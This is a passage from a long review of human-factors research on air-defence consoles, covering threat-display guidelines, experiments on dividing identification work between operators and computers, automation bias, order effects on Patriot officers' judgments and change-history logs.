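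The other 12 include speed, course, distance, manoeuvres, and whether friendly ships or fighters are close enough to help. Speed and course are not among the first six, which is a little surprising because software that ranks threats relies heavily on both. Perhaps officers first want to identify an aircraft, and its origin and IFF reply are better evidence of what it is than its speed.

The officers first guessed the type of aircraft. Each type had a template, which is Liebhaber and Feher's term for the relevant cues, the expected range of values for each, and a starting threat rating. The templates for airliners and military jets differed but shared some cues. The officers then compared the track with the template in a fairly fixed order, starting with origin and IFF together, then intelligence, altitude and air lane, and then the radar signature. The better the track fitted the template,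 the lower they rated its threat.

The researchers turned this into a step-by-step model. Suppose an officer takes a track for an airliner and expects it to be at 20,000 feet or higher, but it is at 10,000. The model lowers the track's fit by the weight of the altitude cue. It also adjusts the 1-to-7 threat rating by an amount that depends on the value observed. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. The model stops after the six main cues if they all match. Otherwise, it checks the remaining cues in the template until the fit recovers or the cues run out.

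An officer can also explain a mismatch away, for instance by deciding that the airliner is low because it has just taken off. In about 36 per cent of the cases with unexpected data, the officers offered an explanation or a guess about the aircraft's intent. A conflicting value in one of the six main cues was likely to change their threat rating. But the officers fitted the conflicting value into the template they already had, and the researchers found no sign that anyone switched to another.

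This closely matches the Vincennes case, where neither the civilian reply nor the steady climb changed the crew's belief that the track was an F-14. The airliner's low altitude was normal a few minutes after take-off, but it would not have fit a template for an airliner at cruising height. For an officer in that position, a prompt to try another template is more useful than more data.

Liebhaber and Feher also wrote a rule-based algorithm from the model and compared its threat ratings with those of 17 experienced officers. The correlation was 0.708 (p = 0.022), and the algorithm's ratings fell within the range of the officers' ratings. If the test was two-sided, these figures imply only about ten data points, which would give the correlation a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.93. The test was not fully independent, because the officers' ratings came from the same study that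 had supplied the order of importance of the cues. It also measured agreement with officers rather than accuracy about aircraft, so an algorithm that copied a mistake the officers shared would still score well.

### From the cues to a display

The research led to seven guidelines for the content of a threat display. The support for them varies a good deal.

| What the display should show | Main support |
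|---|---|
| A window beside the selected track with its rating, history and cues | Officers' preferences |
| Threat in graphic form, as high, medium or low, without a number | Officers' preferences, and studies of how people read probabilities |
| How the rating has changed over time | Officers' requests, and a theory that people judge evidence by building a story |
| Every cue the software used, with its raw value | Earlier interviews with officers |
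| The cues in order of importance | The order in which officers used them |
| How far each cue raises or lowers the rating | Officers' preferences, and the finding that single cues sway them |
| A separate list of all tracks, most threatening first | Officers' requests |

The proposed window lists the cues down the left-hand side, with their raw values beside them. A bar next to each value shows how much it raises or lowers the threat rating. The officer can see, for example, that a track ranks high mainly because of its altitude, and check whether that makes sense. The list must contain the cues the algorithm used, because otherwise the officer would be checking an explanation unrelated to the rating. The window also shows any earlier track numbers for the same aircraft, which might have exposed the possible mix-up of numbers on Vincennes.

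The officers disliked numerical threat ratings because they thought of threat as a fuzzy judgement and felt that a number implied false precision. That is reasonable, but with only three words, a track could move some way up the seven-point scale and remain "medium". Operators would have to look for the trend in the rating history, which keeps all seven levels.

Some of the guidelines conflict. Listing the cues in the officers' usual order makes the window quick to read, but it also encourages officers to stop after the first few. Liebhaber and Feher recognised this and added the bars partly to counter it. Experiments with Patriot crews found that the order in which evidence arrives can itself change an officer's judgement.

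Oddly, the seven guidelines leave out two recommendations from 1992 interviews with air-defence officers, which were to let the operator compare alternative hypotheses about a track and to show how common an event is. The proposed window gives the evidence for and against a high threat rating, but it doesn't set "airliner" beside "fighter" and show how well the track fits each. Since the officers in these studies did not switch templates on their own, that comparison might have helped them more than anything else in the window. The Navy's earlier prototype, tested in simulators, did include a tool for weighing the explanations of a track. Experienced users found its ranking of threats too simple, which prompted the studies of cues.

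### What soldiers wanted on the THAAD console

The Army asked future users of THAAD a narrower question, which was how to arrange a crowded table of data. For *Information Detail and Display Concepts for Critical Decisions in Ballistic Missile Defense*, Markert, Knapp and Reynolds (1996) gave soldiers and the system's design engineers paper copies of two console windows. One was the engagement queue, which showed ten items of information about each incoming missile. The other described a selected track, with 18 items before an engagement and 25 during one. Participants read a short scenario, then had 20 seconds to mark the three most and three least useful items in the queue, and 60 seconds to mark the five most and five least useful in the track window.

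In the queue, both groups ranked the threatened asset first and put the method of fire and the coverage from lower-altitude defences at the bottom. The engineers ranked the engagement's status third and the time left for a last launch second, while the soldiers ranked them eighth and seventh. In the detailed window, however, the soldiers ranked engagement status first, so an item's importance evidently depends on the window.

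What the soldiers needed also changed with the scenario. During general monitoring, the item in the queue they cared about most was the earliest time they could launch. After new intelligence about the threat, more of them marked that time as unimportant than as important. A fixed column order will therefore sometimes be wrong.

The percentages imply that only five soldiers and three engineers took part, so one person could shift a result considerably. Markert and colleagues sensibly concluded that users should join the design process early. Their more specific advice, to move low-ranked items to less prominent places, is riskier. In the detailed window, three items tied for last among the soldiers, including track quality and the track's source radar. A crew would want both if a track came from electromagnetic interference, as Hawley later said happened in the F/A-18 shootdown. But neither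 scenario involved a doubtful track, so the soldiers had no reason to choose them.

A designer could keep such items off the main screen and show them only when something is wrong with the track. This works only if the software can detect the problem.

### Help within seconds, and rules the crew can see

Even well-chosen information is of little use if the operator has to hunt for it. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (Hawley, 1994) uses Jens Rasmussen's classification of human work to explain why this problem is so hard in air defence.

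Skill-based behaviour happens without conscious control, such as entering a familiar command at a keyboard. In rule-based behaviour, a person consciously follows a stored rule, such as labelling an aircraft "friend" if it gives a valid friendly reply. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits and the person has to reason through the problem, as when an officer tries to understand why an aircraft on a friendly route is not answering. These boundaries shift with practice, so an expert may do a task automatically that a novice does by consciously following rules.

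Automation takes over most of the skill-based work and the simple rules. The operator keeps the knowledge-based work and the hardest rule-based work, which includes deciding which set of rules applies. This work requires the slowest kind of thinking, and the job allows only seconds for it. Help systems at that time used tabs and pull-down menus, and Hawley pointed out that crews would have no time to browse them. Crews needed help "at their fingertips", from an aid that could almost predict what they would want to know.

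This describes the need convincingly, but anticipating it is difficult because software is most likely to misjudge what would be useful in unusual cases, when the operator needs the most help. Hawley suggested that research on how team members share an understanding of their task might help. He also passed on a warning that displays made of many windows give operators several keyhole views and no peripheral vision. A pop-up aid could easily add another narrow view.

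Hawley also proposed letting crews see the machine's rules and divide them between the machine and themselves. Patriot already applied rules, but much of its logic was fixed in the software and invisible to operators. Hawley wanted to write the logic out as if-then rules in an expert system, a program that reasons from such rules. The crew would assign some rules to the machine, adjust those rules' settings to local conditions, and apply the rest themselves. Hamill and Gersh had proposed that operators write the rules as they worked, but Hawley thought choosing from an existing set would probably be more effective.

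A crew could, for example, identify some or all tracks itself, then let the machine handle the engagements. Under a heavy attack, it could give the machine more of the work. After several battles, planners would look for rules that had failed and replace them during a lull, without waiting for new software. Hawley did not think Patriot's semi-automatic mode gave crews this sort of control. He compared its keyboard entries and switch actions to the routine log entries that some earlier designers had required to keep operators alert. Operators could make those log entries without thinking about what they meant.

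Nobody can read a set of rules with ten seconds left to decide, so the crew would do most of the reading before an attack. If the crew in the Tornado case had seen the over-broad missile criteria in advance, it might have narrowed them or chosen to classify missiles itself. To do so, it would have needed good intelligence about Iraqi weapons and the confidence to overrule the developers.

Hawley had no evidence that operators would divide the work sensibly, and he warned that a crew able to change the division could lose track of what the machine was doing. He later suspected much the same mistake in the F/A-18 shootdown. He planned to study these problems on a simulator that ran on an ordinary PC. His team finished the first prototype in January 1993, but the contract ended for lack of funds before any experiment took place, so his case for sharing the rules has only argument to support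 it.

### Training as an alternative

All these proposals assume that operators would judge tracks better if they had better information. But the Navy concluded after Vincennes that situation awareness comes from expertise. If crews don't understand the information they already have, the money might do more good in training.

Interviews with Patriot soldiers give some support to this view. Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators, who each ranked eight possible problems by how much they could harm a mission. The researchers scored the most harmful problem 8 and the least harmful 1. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest mean score, 6.9, and at least half of the soldiers ranked it most harmful. Failure to integrate critical information came second, with a mean of 5.6. Track identification averaged 3.8 and automation bias 3.0.

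When the researchers asked soldiers which single skill would help most, 8 of the 31 responses concerned knowledge of the system and 7 concerned critical or adaptive thinking. Soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, often on deployment. A soldier might know, for example, which setting to change after an order but not how the change affected the system's performance.

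The low score for automation bias is hard to reconcile with Hawley's diagnosis of the 2003 shootdowns. Most of the soldiers thought that training since then had dealt with the danger of unquestioningly accepting a firing recommendation. They may be right, but the card defined the problem as accepting recommendations without thought, and few people would describe themselves that way. The warrant officers, who are the system's technical specialists, worried about it more than the others, though the groups were too small for a proper comparison. Drzymala and colleagues also concluded that automation bias often results from poor knowledge of the system, which the soldiers ranked above automation bias itself.

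The researchers named six skills for crews to develop: crew coordination, decision-making, interpretation, situation awareness, system operation and vigilance. Their seven training proposals included teaching operators why the system does something as well as which buttons to press. They also wanted crews to discuss scenarios away from the console, learn how the wider command network fits together, and practise one another's roles before deployment.

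Graves and colleagues had already developed and validated a training tool along these lines, the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer. This desktop module introduces less experienced crew members to complex fire-control problems. This kind of training can present rare cases, such as a mislabelled friendly aircraft, far more often than crews would see them on deployment. Only a test at a real console, late in a long shift, can show whether crews apply what they learned.

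The interviews do not establish that expertise matters more than the display, because Drzymala and colleagues were looking for training needs and none of their eight cards named a badly designed screen. The soldiers mentioned display problems anyway. They said a cluttered scope can make an operator fixate on one piece of information, and operators who misunderstand the system's modes may ignore alerts or turn them off.

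How much operators have to learn about a system depends partly on how much the console shows them. If it showed which cue or rule had produced a label, they would not have to memorise as much of the logic. Expertise also cannot supply a missing fact, such as that a friendly aircraft's transponder has failed. And the Army cannot count on operators having long experience at the console, since those in the study averaged 2.9 years with Patriot, compared with 13 for the trainers.

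In a 1994 report, Hawley noted a growing view that expert systems could let relatively unskilled people perform almost as well as trained experts, which might reduce the cost of training. But he also cited the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who feared that automated systems were "riding on the skills of former manual operators", and that a new generation that only ever chose among the computer's suggestions might never acquire those skills. If she was right, a good display could improve the current crew's performance but leave later crews less able to notice when the display is wrong. Practice with the aid switched off would be a sensible precaution.

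### What officers cannot report

The more practised officers are, the less of their process they can describe in interviews, because skill-based behaviour is by definition outside conscious control. When asked, they may give a tidy account based more on the manual than on what they did. Liebhaber and Feher reduced this problem by recording which cues people used and in what order. People used the cues in a fixed order, but Liebhaber and Feher thought this might have come partly from the demands of the task they had set. They called for more research on how officers form templates and what brings one to mind.

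People also find it hard to ask for information they have never had. The 18 cues cover the aircraft, its surroundings and the help available nearby, but not whether the ship's own sensors are working. An officer who checks IFF second assumes that the equipment can receive a reply, and on Gettysburg that assumption was false. A designer who worked only from the list of cues would leave sensor status off the display.

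A preference for a display also does not show that it works. The officers liked bars, verbal ratings and a window close to the track. Liebhaber and Feher expected these features to reduce both misses and false alarms, but the studies behind the guidelines did not measure misses or false alarms with the proposed window in use.

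## Experiments on dividing the work between operator and computer

Since the 1980s, researchers have used simulations to compare ways of dividing the work between operator and computer. In some, the computer labels every track and the operator corrects its mistakes. In others, the computer only supplies information, or picks out the tracks that need a person's attention. Experimenters know which simulated aircraft are hostile, so they can count misses and false alarms, which studies of officers' preferences do not measure.

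### Screening and override

In the early 1980s, Patriot's computer made almost all of that system's identification decisions, while crews of Hawk, another US Army missile system, made almost all of theirs themselves. The Army planned to make Hawk more like Patriot, although Patriot personnel had told researchers that operators were bored in the fully automatic mode and lacked confidence in it. *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985) tested whether an intermediate division of the work would be better.

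The 24 participants came from schools and universities in northern Virginia, and none were air-defence operators. Each aircraft moved down a simulated radar screen for about a minute, while a second screen listed data about it. Both the participant and the computer had four cues: whether the aircraft was in a safe corridor, its altitude, its IFF reply and its radio frequency. Each was right 60 per cent of the time. A fifth cue, the side of the screen on which the aircraft appeared, was right 76 per cent of the time, but the computer did not use it. The instructions gave the locations of the friendly and enemy bases, but participants had to work out for themselves how reliable this cue was. It represented local knowledge that a crew may have but a developer may lack.

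The experiment compared four arrangements:

- **Manual:** every aircraft started as unknown, and the participant chose which to shoot.
- **Screening:** the computer labelled an aircraft if at least three of its four cues agreed. It marked the rest as unknown and left them to the participant, who could also reverse its labels.
- **Override:** the computer labelled every aircraft, choosing at random when its cues split evenly, and the participant could reverse any label.
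- **Automatic:** the computer decided alone. Chinnis and colleagues calculated this result instead of running it.

Each participant spent a two-hour session on each of the other three, beginning with a practice block of 250 aircraft. The screen showed six aircraft at low load, with a new one every 11 seconds, and 15 at high load, with a new one every four seconds.

The main results cover only the aircraft whose four shared cues split two against two. The best policy for these aircraft was to follow the fifth cue, and the scores measure how often participants did so.

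| Arrangement | Best choice at low load (%) | Best choice at high load (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 74.6 | 61.3 |
| Screening | 72.2 | 70.9 |
| Override | 71.7 | 64.5 |
| Computer alone (calculated) | 50.0 | 50.0 |

At low load, every form of human participation scored more than 20 points higher than the computer alone, with no reliable difference between the forms. At high load, the manual score fell by 13 points and the override score by seven, while the screening score hardly changed. The evidence that screening beats manual work at high load is fairly strong (p = 0.005). The evidence that it beats override is weaker (p = 0.074), and the individual scores are another reason for caution. Thirteen of the 24 participants did better with screening, seven did better with override and four did equally well with both. Two participants account for more than half of the average difference.

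The practical gain was also smaller than the difference in scores, because the fifth cue was wrong 24 per cent of the time. Under high load, the share of these aircraft identified correctly works out at about 61 per cent for screening, 58 for override and 56 for manual.

Screening may have done better partly because it marked the doubtful tracks. Under override, an aircraft that the computer had labelled at random carried the same "friend" or "hostile" label as any other, so participants had to read the data to find the doubtful ones. An override display that marked them might have done as well as screening.

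The two arrangements also differed in what happened to doubtful aircraft that the participant did not reach. Under screening, these aircraft survived, because the system destroyed an unknown aircraft only if the participant typed its number. Under override, the computer had already labelled about half of them hostile, and the system shot those down. The experiment penalised shooting a friend and sparing an enemy equally, and Chinnis and colleagues reported one combined score, which does not show whether screening reduced false alarms, misses or both.

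Participants also found out within about a minute whether each decision was right, which must have helped them learn the fifth cue. Real crews get much less feedback, and Chinnis and colleagues proposed giving participants less in later experiments.

### When the computer is confident and wrong

Screening helps a busy operator choose which tracks to inspect. In an invented example, an operator has time to inspect eight of 20 tracks, and five of the 20 have conflicting cues. An operator who picks eight at random will inspect two of those five on average. If the computer recognises the conflicts and sends those five tracks to the operator, the operator can inspect them all and still have time for three others. An experienced officer would probably gain less, since officers do not pick tracks at random.

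Suppose that one of the other 15 tracks is a friendly aircraft that the computer has confidently labelled hostile. Random inspection gives the operator a 40 per cent chance of looking at it. Screening leaves only three inspections for these 15 tracks, so the chance falls to 20 per cent, or to zero if the operator stops after the flagged tracks. Screening therefore makes the operator less likely to find a confident error.

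Such errors were common in the 1985 simulation. The table follows from the probabilities that Chinnis and colleagues gave the four shared cues.

| Split of the computer's four cues | Share of all aircraft (%) | Computer's choice correct (%) | Who decides under screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four to none | 15.5 | 83.5 | Computer, unless reversed |
| Three to one | 49.9 | 69.2 | Computer, unless reversed |
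| Two to two | 34.6 | 50.0 | Participant |

About 27 per cent of the labels that the computer assigned under screening would have been wrong. The most troublesome aircraft were those on which three cues agreed and the fifth cue pointed the other way. They made up about a fifth of all aircraft, and the computer mislabelled 58 per cent of them. A participant who understood the fifth cue should have reversed the label every time, but the computer never flagged these aircraft. Chinnis and colleagues did not report how often participants reversed the labels, so the experiment does not show whether screening led people to neglect these aircraft.

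Sending more tracks to the operator is only a partial remedy. If the computer had also flagged every aircraft whose cues split three to one, it would have passed on nearly 85 per cent of the aircraft, which is close to manual work. No threshold helps when all the computer's evidence is misleading. A test for conflicting cues would probably not have flagged the British Tornado in 2003, because the aircraft's cues agreed.

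Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that imperfect aids also impair professionals. They studied controllers using an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. Misses tended to do more harm than false alarms, though the difference was only marginal. If the difference is real, it matters for screening, because an operator who relies on flags has little reason to look at an unflagged track.

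### Tracks that are important but not yet urgent

A screening aid that flags the right tracks can still do harm by drawing attention away from others. Adelman and colleagues (1993), in *Real-Time Expert-System Interfaces, Cognitive Processes, and Task Performance*, compared several interfaces to a real-time expert system. The results supported the principle that the interface should direct operators to the cases that need them most. But operators handled less critical, though still important, cases worse with an interface that did this than with one that let them choose where to look.

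In air defence, for example, an aircraft ten minutes away might not be answering IFF while a missile is 30 seconds from the ship. The aid should plainly direct the officer to the missile. But an officer who was free to look around might have noticed the aircraft between other tasks and asked someone to call it on the radio. If the aid draws attention to the aircraft only when it becomes urgent, there may be no time left for the call. The separate list of all tracks that Liebhaber and Feher recommended would at least keep the aircraft in view, provided the officer has time to read the list.

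Adelman and colleagues also tested a facility for generating rules. It improved performance with every interface, but by less than they had expected. This gives some experimental support for letting crews shape the computer's rules, although in Hawley's version crews chose rules from an existing set.

### Changing the division during an attack

Screening divides the work track by track. The division can also change over time, with the computer taking on more as the load rises. Hawley called this flexible automation in his 1994 report. In one form, an operator hands tasks to the computer when busy and takes them back later.

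Handing tasks to the computer also takes work. Hawley cited research by Kirlik, who pointed out that the operator has to program, engage and disengage the aid. Operators have the least time to do this when they most need the help. At the high load in the 1985 experiment, an operator who spent 12 seconds changing settings would have had three new aircraft to deal with.

The alternative is adaptive automation, in which the computer decides when to step in. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes several triggers the computer could use, including critical mission events, a model of the operator's workload, and measurements of the operator's performance or physiology. In the paper's experiments, people supervised several uncrewed vehicles on simulated reconnaissance missions. The results favoured adaptive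 automation as a way to improve performance, balance workload and raise situation awareness.

Billings and Woods had objected in 1994 that an adaptive system could become less predictable, which is a serious concern in air defence. Hawley thought the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown may have lost track of the batteries' mode, even though people had set it. If the system had changed modes by itself, the director would have had one more thing to keep track of. The reconnaissance experiments are a reason to try adaptive help with finding and sorting tracks, but they are weak grounds for letting a system switch itself from needing the operator's consent to acting unless the operator vetoes it.

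### Aids that inform and aids that recommend

An aid can give the operator organised information about a track, or it can recommend a conclusion or action. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared the two in a simulated air-defence task with an imperfect aid, giving some participants information about a target's status and others a recommendation about its identity. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that the aid's mistakes did more damage when it gave a recommendation.

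Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) confirmed this in a more realistic simulation of a ground battle. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. The information aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the choice to the participant. Of the three recommendation aids, one ranked all the pairings, one gave the best three, and one gave only the best. The recommendations were correct 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other.

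Correct recommendations improved accuracy more than the information aid did, and the benefit grew as the aid narrowed the choice. They also significantly shortened decision times. When the recommendations were wrong, accuracy dropped sharply with all three recommendation aids, even the one that ranked every option, but there was no such drop with the information aid. Accuracy dropped more when the aid was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent, presumably because people check less when mistakes are rare.

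Average accuracy can hide this harm. In an invented example, operators judge 95 per cent of tracks correctly when the recommendation is right and 50 per cent when it is wrong. With information alone, they judge 85 per cent correctly on every kind of track. If the recommendations are right on 80 tracks out of 100, operators make 14 errors with the aid and 15 with information alone. But ten of the 14 errors fall on the 20 tracks that the aid got wrong, where operators with information alone would make only three. If the aid fails mainly on friendly aircraft with broken transponders, most of those ten errors are fratricides.

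Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can highly automate the gathering and analysis of information, but should automate decisions only moderately unless the software is almost perfectly reliable. The evidence comes partly from Parasuraman's own experiments, which test a model he helped to write. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey reached a similar conclusion in 2014 from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better at routine work, but they had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

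An air-defence label is hard to classify as either an information aid or a decision aid. In the four-stage model, identification is part of analysing information, so a designer could automate it heavily. Crocoll and Coury treated a recommendation about identity as a decision aid, and the recommendation did the damage typical of such aids. Their classification seems to suit air defence better. When the rules of engagement let a crew fire on anything the system labels an anti-radiation missile, the label is very nearly a recommendation to fire. An information aid in their sense would have to show a Patriot officer the speed, height, route and IFF reply without a label, or at least before the label.

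An information aid works because the operator can still see the data and judge the options independently, but the data still has to be correct. The Iranian operator who shot down Flight 752 had wrong bearings on his display, and an aid that laid them out clearly would have misled him just as much. These experiments support showing operators the evidence when the software's conclusion may be wrong, but they give much weaker support for doing so when the sensors may be at fault.

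### Consent against veto

A recommendation becomes more dangerous if the system can act on it without the operator's answer. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, studied this in an experiment where one operator supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy a set of targets within a limited time. They compared four levels of decision support, at a low and a high rate of changes to the plan. At the highest level, the drones acted unless the operator vetoed the action.

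Veto mode gave the best performance on several measures, but it also led drones to destroy friendly targets by mistake more often. The four levels also gave the operator different planning displays, so the comparison was not purely between consent and veto. The task also did not involve identifying incoming aircraft. Still, the pattern is what one would expect when an operator has too little time to check every action.

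A variation on the earlier case shows why. The system proposes 20 shots, 19 at hostile tracks and one at a friendly aircraft, and the operator can check eight. In consent mode, a careful operator approves only shots they have checked, so on average about 11 hostile tracks get through, but the friendly aircraft is safe. In veto mode, the system fires at all 19 hostile tracks, and there is a 60 per cent chance that it also shoots the friendly aircraft. Veto mode is better on average unless shooting at a friendly aircraft is more than 19 times as bad as letting a hostile track through. A scoring system that counts destroyed targets and gives modest penalties for mistakes will therefore tend to favour veto mode.

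The calculation assumes that the operator in consent mode approves only proposals they have checked. If a tired or frightened operator approves all 20, consent offers no more protection than veto. Screening or a better display of the evidence can help the operator check more proposals.

More decision support does not always help, however. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, the worst results came from the level of support designed to be collaborative, which predicted when the operator might become overloaded and suggested ways to reduce the workload. The display showed these predictions on a picture of the upcoming schedule, and operators became overwhelmed as they tried to improve the whole schedule for all four drones instead of dealing with the next few minutes. A console that shows an air-defence officer every threat forecast for the next ten minutes could cause the same problem,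 especially if the officer can do nothing yet about most of them.

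## Experiments on the order and history of evidence about a track

At a real console, the cues about a track arrive one after another. An aircraft may appear inside an air corridor, fail to answer IFF half a minute later, and then turn towards the defended airfield. By the time the system proposes to fire, the officer has usually formed a view from the earlier cues. If that view affects how the officer interprets later ones, two officers who saw the same evidence can disagree about whether to shoot.

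### Why theory predicts that the latest cue will dominate

Ideally, the order in which someone learns a set of facts would not affect their conclusion. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining evidence, each independent cue multiplies the odds that the track is hostile by some factor, and the product is the same in any order.

In 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn argued that people adjust their current belief after each new item of evidence, by an amount that depends on both the belief and the item. Let $S$ be an officer's belief that a track is hostile, from 0 to 1. In a simple version of their belief-updating model, a hostile cue of strength $a$ moves the belief to $S + a(1-S)$, and a friendly cue of strength $b$ moves it to $S(1-b)$. A friendly cue therefore has a large effect on an officer who is almost sure that the track is hostile, and hardly any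 on one who already thinks it is friendly.

This is enough to produce an order effect. If the hostile cue comes first, the officer ends at

$$\big(S + a(1-S)\big)(1-b)$$

and if the friendly cue comes first, at

$$S(1-b) + a\big(1 - S(1-b)\big)$$

The second expression is larger than the first by $ab$, whatever the starting belief. The officer's final belief is always closer to the later cue, and the difference is largest when both cues are strong. Psychologists call this a recency effect. The opposite, in which early information dominates, is a primacy effect.

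The table works through an invented case with three cues. An aircraft does not answer IFF (hostile, strength 0.5), leaves its air corridor (hostile, 0.4) and slows down (friendly, 0.6, because pilots slow down to land). The officer starts at 0.5.

| Step | Slows down last | Slows down first |
|---|---|---|
| First cue | No IFF reply: 0.75 | Slows down: 0.20 |
| Second cue | Leaves corridor: 0.85 | No IFF reply: 0.60 |
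| Third cue | Slows down: 0.34 | Leaves corridor: 0.76 |

If an officer labels a track by whether the belief is above or below 0.5, the order of the evidence would determine whether the officer calls this aircraft friendly or hostile.

The model predicts recency only when the cues conflict, the person updates after each item, and the series is fairly short. Two cues that point the same way give the same result in either order. Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy in a long series, because people grow less responsive as evidence accumulates. They also expected it when a person takes in a few simple items and judges only at the end. An officer watching a live track updates as the cues arrive and rarely gets more than a dozen, so the model predicts recency.

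### What Patriot officers did

Adelman and Bresnick (1992) studied whether the order of information affects Patriot officers' judgments in *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments*. According to *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995), the officers used the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss and received the same information about a track in different sequences. Under certain conditions, the sequence changed how they identified the track and what action they took against it, which was consistent with the theory's predictions.

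This bias is more serious than most shown in laboratories because it affected engagements. A shift in an estimate from 60 to 70 per cent may not change what an officer does. The experiment is also closer to real work than the studies of students in the previous section. We cannot tell from it how often conflicting cues occur in a war, because the experimenters chose the tracks.

The theory fit the results less well in a later simulator study, which Adelman, Bresnick and three colleagues published in 1996. The earliest information had the most influence. Adelman set out an explanation in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers*, a talk about the research at Fort Bliss. Features of the situation can lead experienced people to interpret the same information differently when it comes in a different order. They rely on the earlier information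 if they can explain the latest away, and on the latest if they can't.

Slowing down, for instance, is easy to explain away. An officer who has already seen the aircraft fail to answer IFF and leave its corridor, and has decided that it is attacking, can read the slowing as the pilot lining up on a target. Suppose instead that the officer sees the aircraft slow down first and takes it for a friend coming home. The officer can then put the missing reply down to a broken transponder, and assume the aircraft left the corridor because it is damaged and taking the shortest way to the runway. These labels are the reverse of those in the table, although the cues and their two orders are the same. A valid coded reply would be much harder to explain away, so an officer who received one last would probably change the label.

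Adelman found that two-person teams, like individuals, reinterpreted evidence. In Patriot, the control officer and the assistant watch the same picture develop. Because they see the evidence in the same order, each is a weaker check on the other than someone seeing it for the first time.

### Overweighting and reinterpretation

Adelman and colleagues distinguished two ways that early information can dominate. An officer may give early cues too much weight and later cues too little, while still understanding correctly what each cue indicates. Or the officer may reinterpret a later cue to fit the view formed from the earlier ones.

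Underweighting later cues and reinterpreting them can produce the same wrong label. Suppose, in the invented case, that the second cue has half its normal strength and the third a quarter. An officer who sees the aircraft slow down last finishes at 0.68, and one who sees it slow down first finishes at 0.46, which gives the same labels as reinterpretation. But when the slowing comes last, an officer who underweights it still becomes less confident that the track is hostile, going from 0.80 to 0.68, while one who reads it as an attack run becomes more confident. An experimenter can therefore tell the mechanisms apart by asking for an estimate after every cue and checking whether the last one raised or lowered it.

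Reinterpretation isn't always a mistake, because cues often depend on one another and an officer who treated each as having a fixed meaning would judge badly. The order of events can also be evidence, because an aircraft that leaves its corridor and then slows down has flown a different path from one that slows down and then leaves. But the order in which the officer learns things, such as whether they called up the IFF reply before the altitude, should make no difference. On a live track the two kinds of order are hard to separate, so some of what looks like bias may be a sensible reading of the flight.

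Reinterpretation also fits the habit that Liebhaber and Feher found among Navy officers, of explaining unexpected data away without switching templates.

### What a history display could correct

Adelman and Bresnick proposed modifying the display, but left it to further research to determine whether this could remove the bias. An obvious modification would be a track history that keeps the early and late cues on the screen together, such as the track profile in the Navy prototype developed after the Vincennes incident.

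A history should help most with recency and overweighting, because the officer no longer has to remember a cue from two minutes ago and can judge all the cues again as a set. But under the Hogarth and Einhorn model, an officer who judges a few simple cues as a set tends to favour the ones at the top of the list, so the designer cannot choose a neutral order.

The display should help much less with reinterpretation. An officer who believes that the track is an attacker will read "slowed down at 14:02" as part of the attack, however clearly it is shown. The comparison of rival explanations that air-defence officers asked for in 1992 would help this officer more. It would show that a cue such as the slowing, which fits "returning friend" and "attacker" equally, does little to distinguish between them.

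Experience may help an officer know when to reconsider, but apparently only in familiar situations. Army researchers gave groups of soldiers scenarios in which threat information accumulated, with weak and strong cues in different orders. Experienced groups were more likely than inexperienced ones to stop and reassess when a strong cue arrived, but only if the scenario was familiar. Few crews have encountered a friendly aircraft with the wrong label, so experience may not help them reconsider in that case.

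### Logs of what changed while the operator looked away

The Fort Bliss experiments concern evidence that the officer has seen. In practice, an officer who is answering the radio or studying another track will miss some evidence. Psychologists call the failure to notice a visible change "change blindness". DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, found a good deal of it in naval command tasks, even on a display with only eight objects of interest.

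Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, review two experiments on CHEX (Change History Explicit), a log they designed for this problem. CHEX adds a row to a table whenever a tracked aircraft does something significant, such as speeding up. The row gives the time, the track number and a short description. Selecting it circles the aircraft on the map and highlights every other change that aircraft has made.

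In their first experiment, undergraduates watched 13 or 40 aircraft and reported threatening changes, both while monitoring and after a minute of mental arithmetic. Those with an ordinary display, comparable to the Navy's, correctly identified only 34 per cent of the critical changes. They had expected to do better, and their confidence fell by 26 per cent after they tried the task. With 40 aircraft on the display, CHEX improved identification speed by 80 per cent. A table with no link to the map helped less, and adding red circles around the changed aircraft brought no further improvement.

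St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, then tested high-speed replay of what the operator missed, an idea that many users and designers find attractive. They gave each of 35 members of the public one of five displays. About 50 aircraft moved over a map resembling the Persian Gulf, and the screen went blank five times in each 15-minute scenario, for 30 seconds or two minutes. The replay ran at 20 times normal speed, so a two-minute gap took six seconds to watch.

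With the ordinary display, participants reported about 60 per cent of the changes. They took an average of 17 seconds to report a change that happened while they were watching. A missile at 1,500 m/s would travel about 25 km in that time. Replay left the detection rate at about 60 per cent and slowed responses, because people who miss changes at normal speed also miss them at high speed, and they aren't watching the live picture during a replay. Participants using CHEX reported every change, taking one second if it happened while they were watching and ten if it happened during an interruption.

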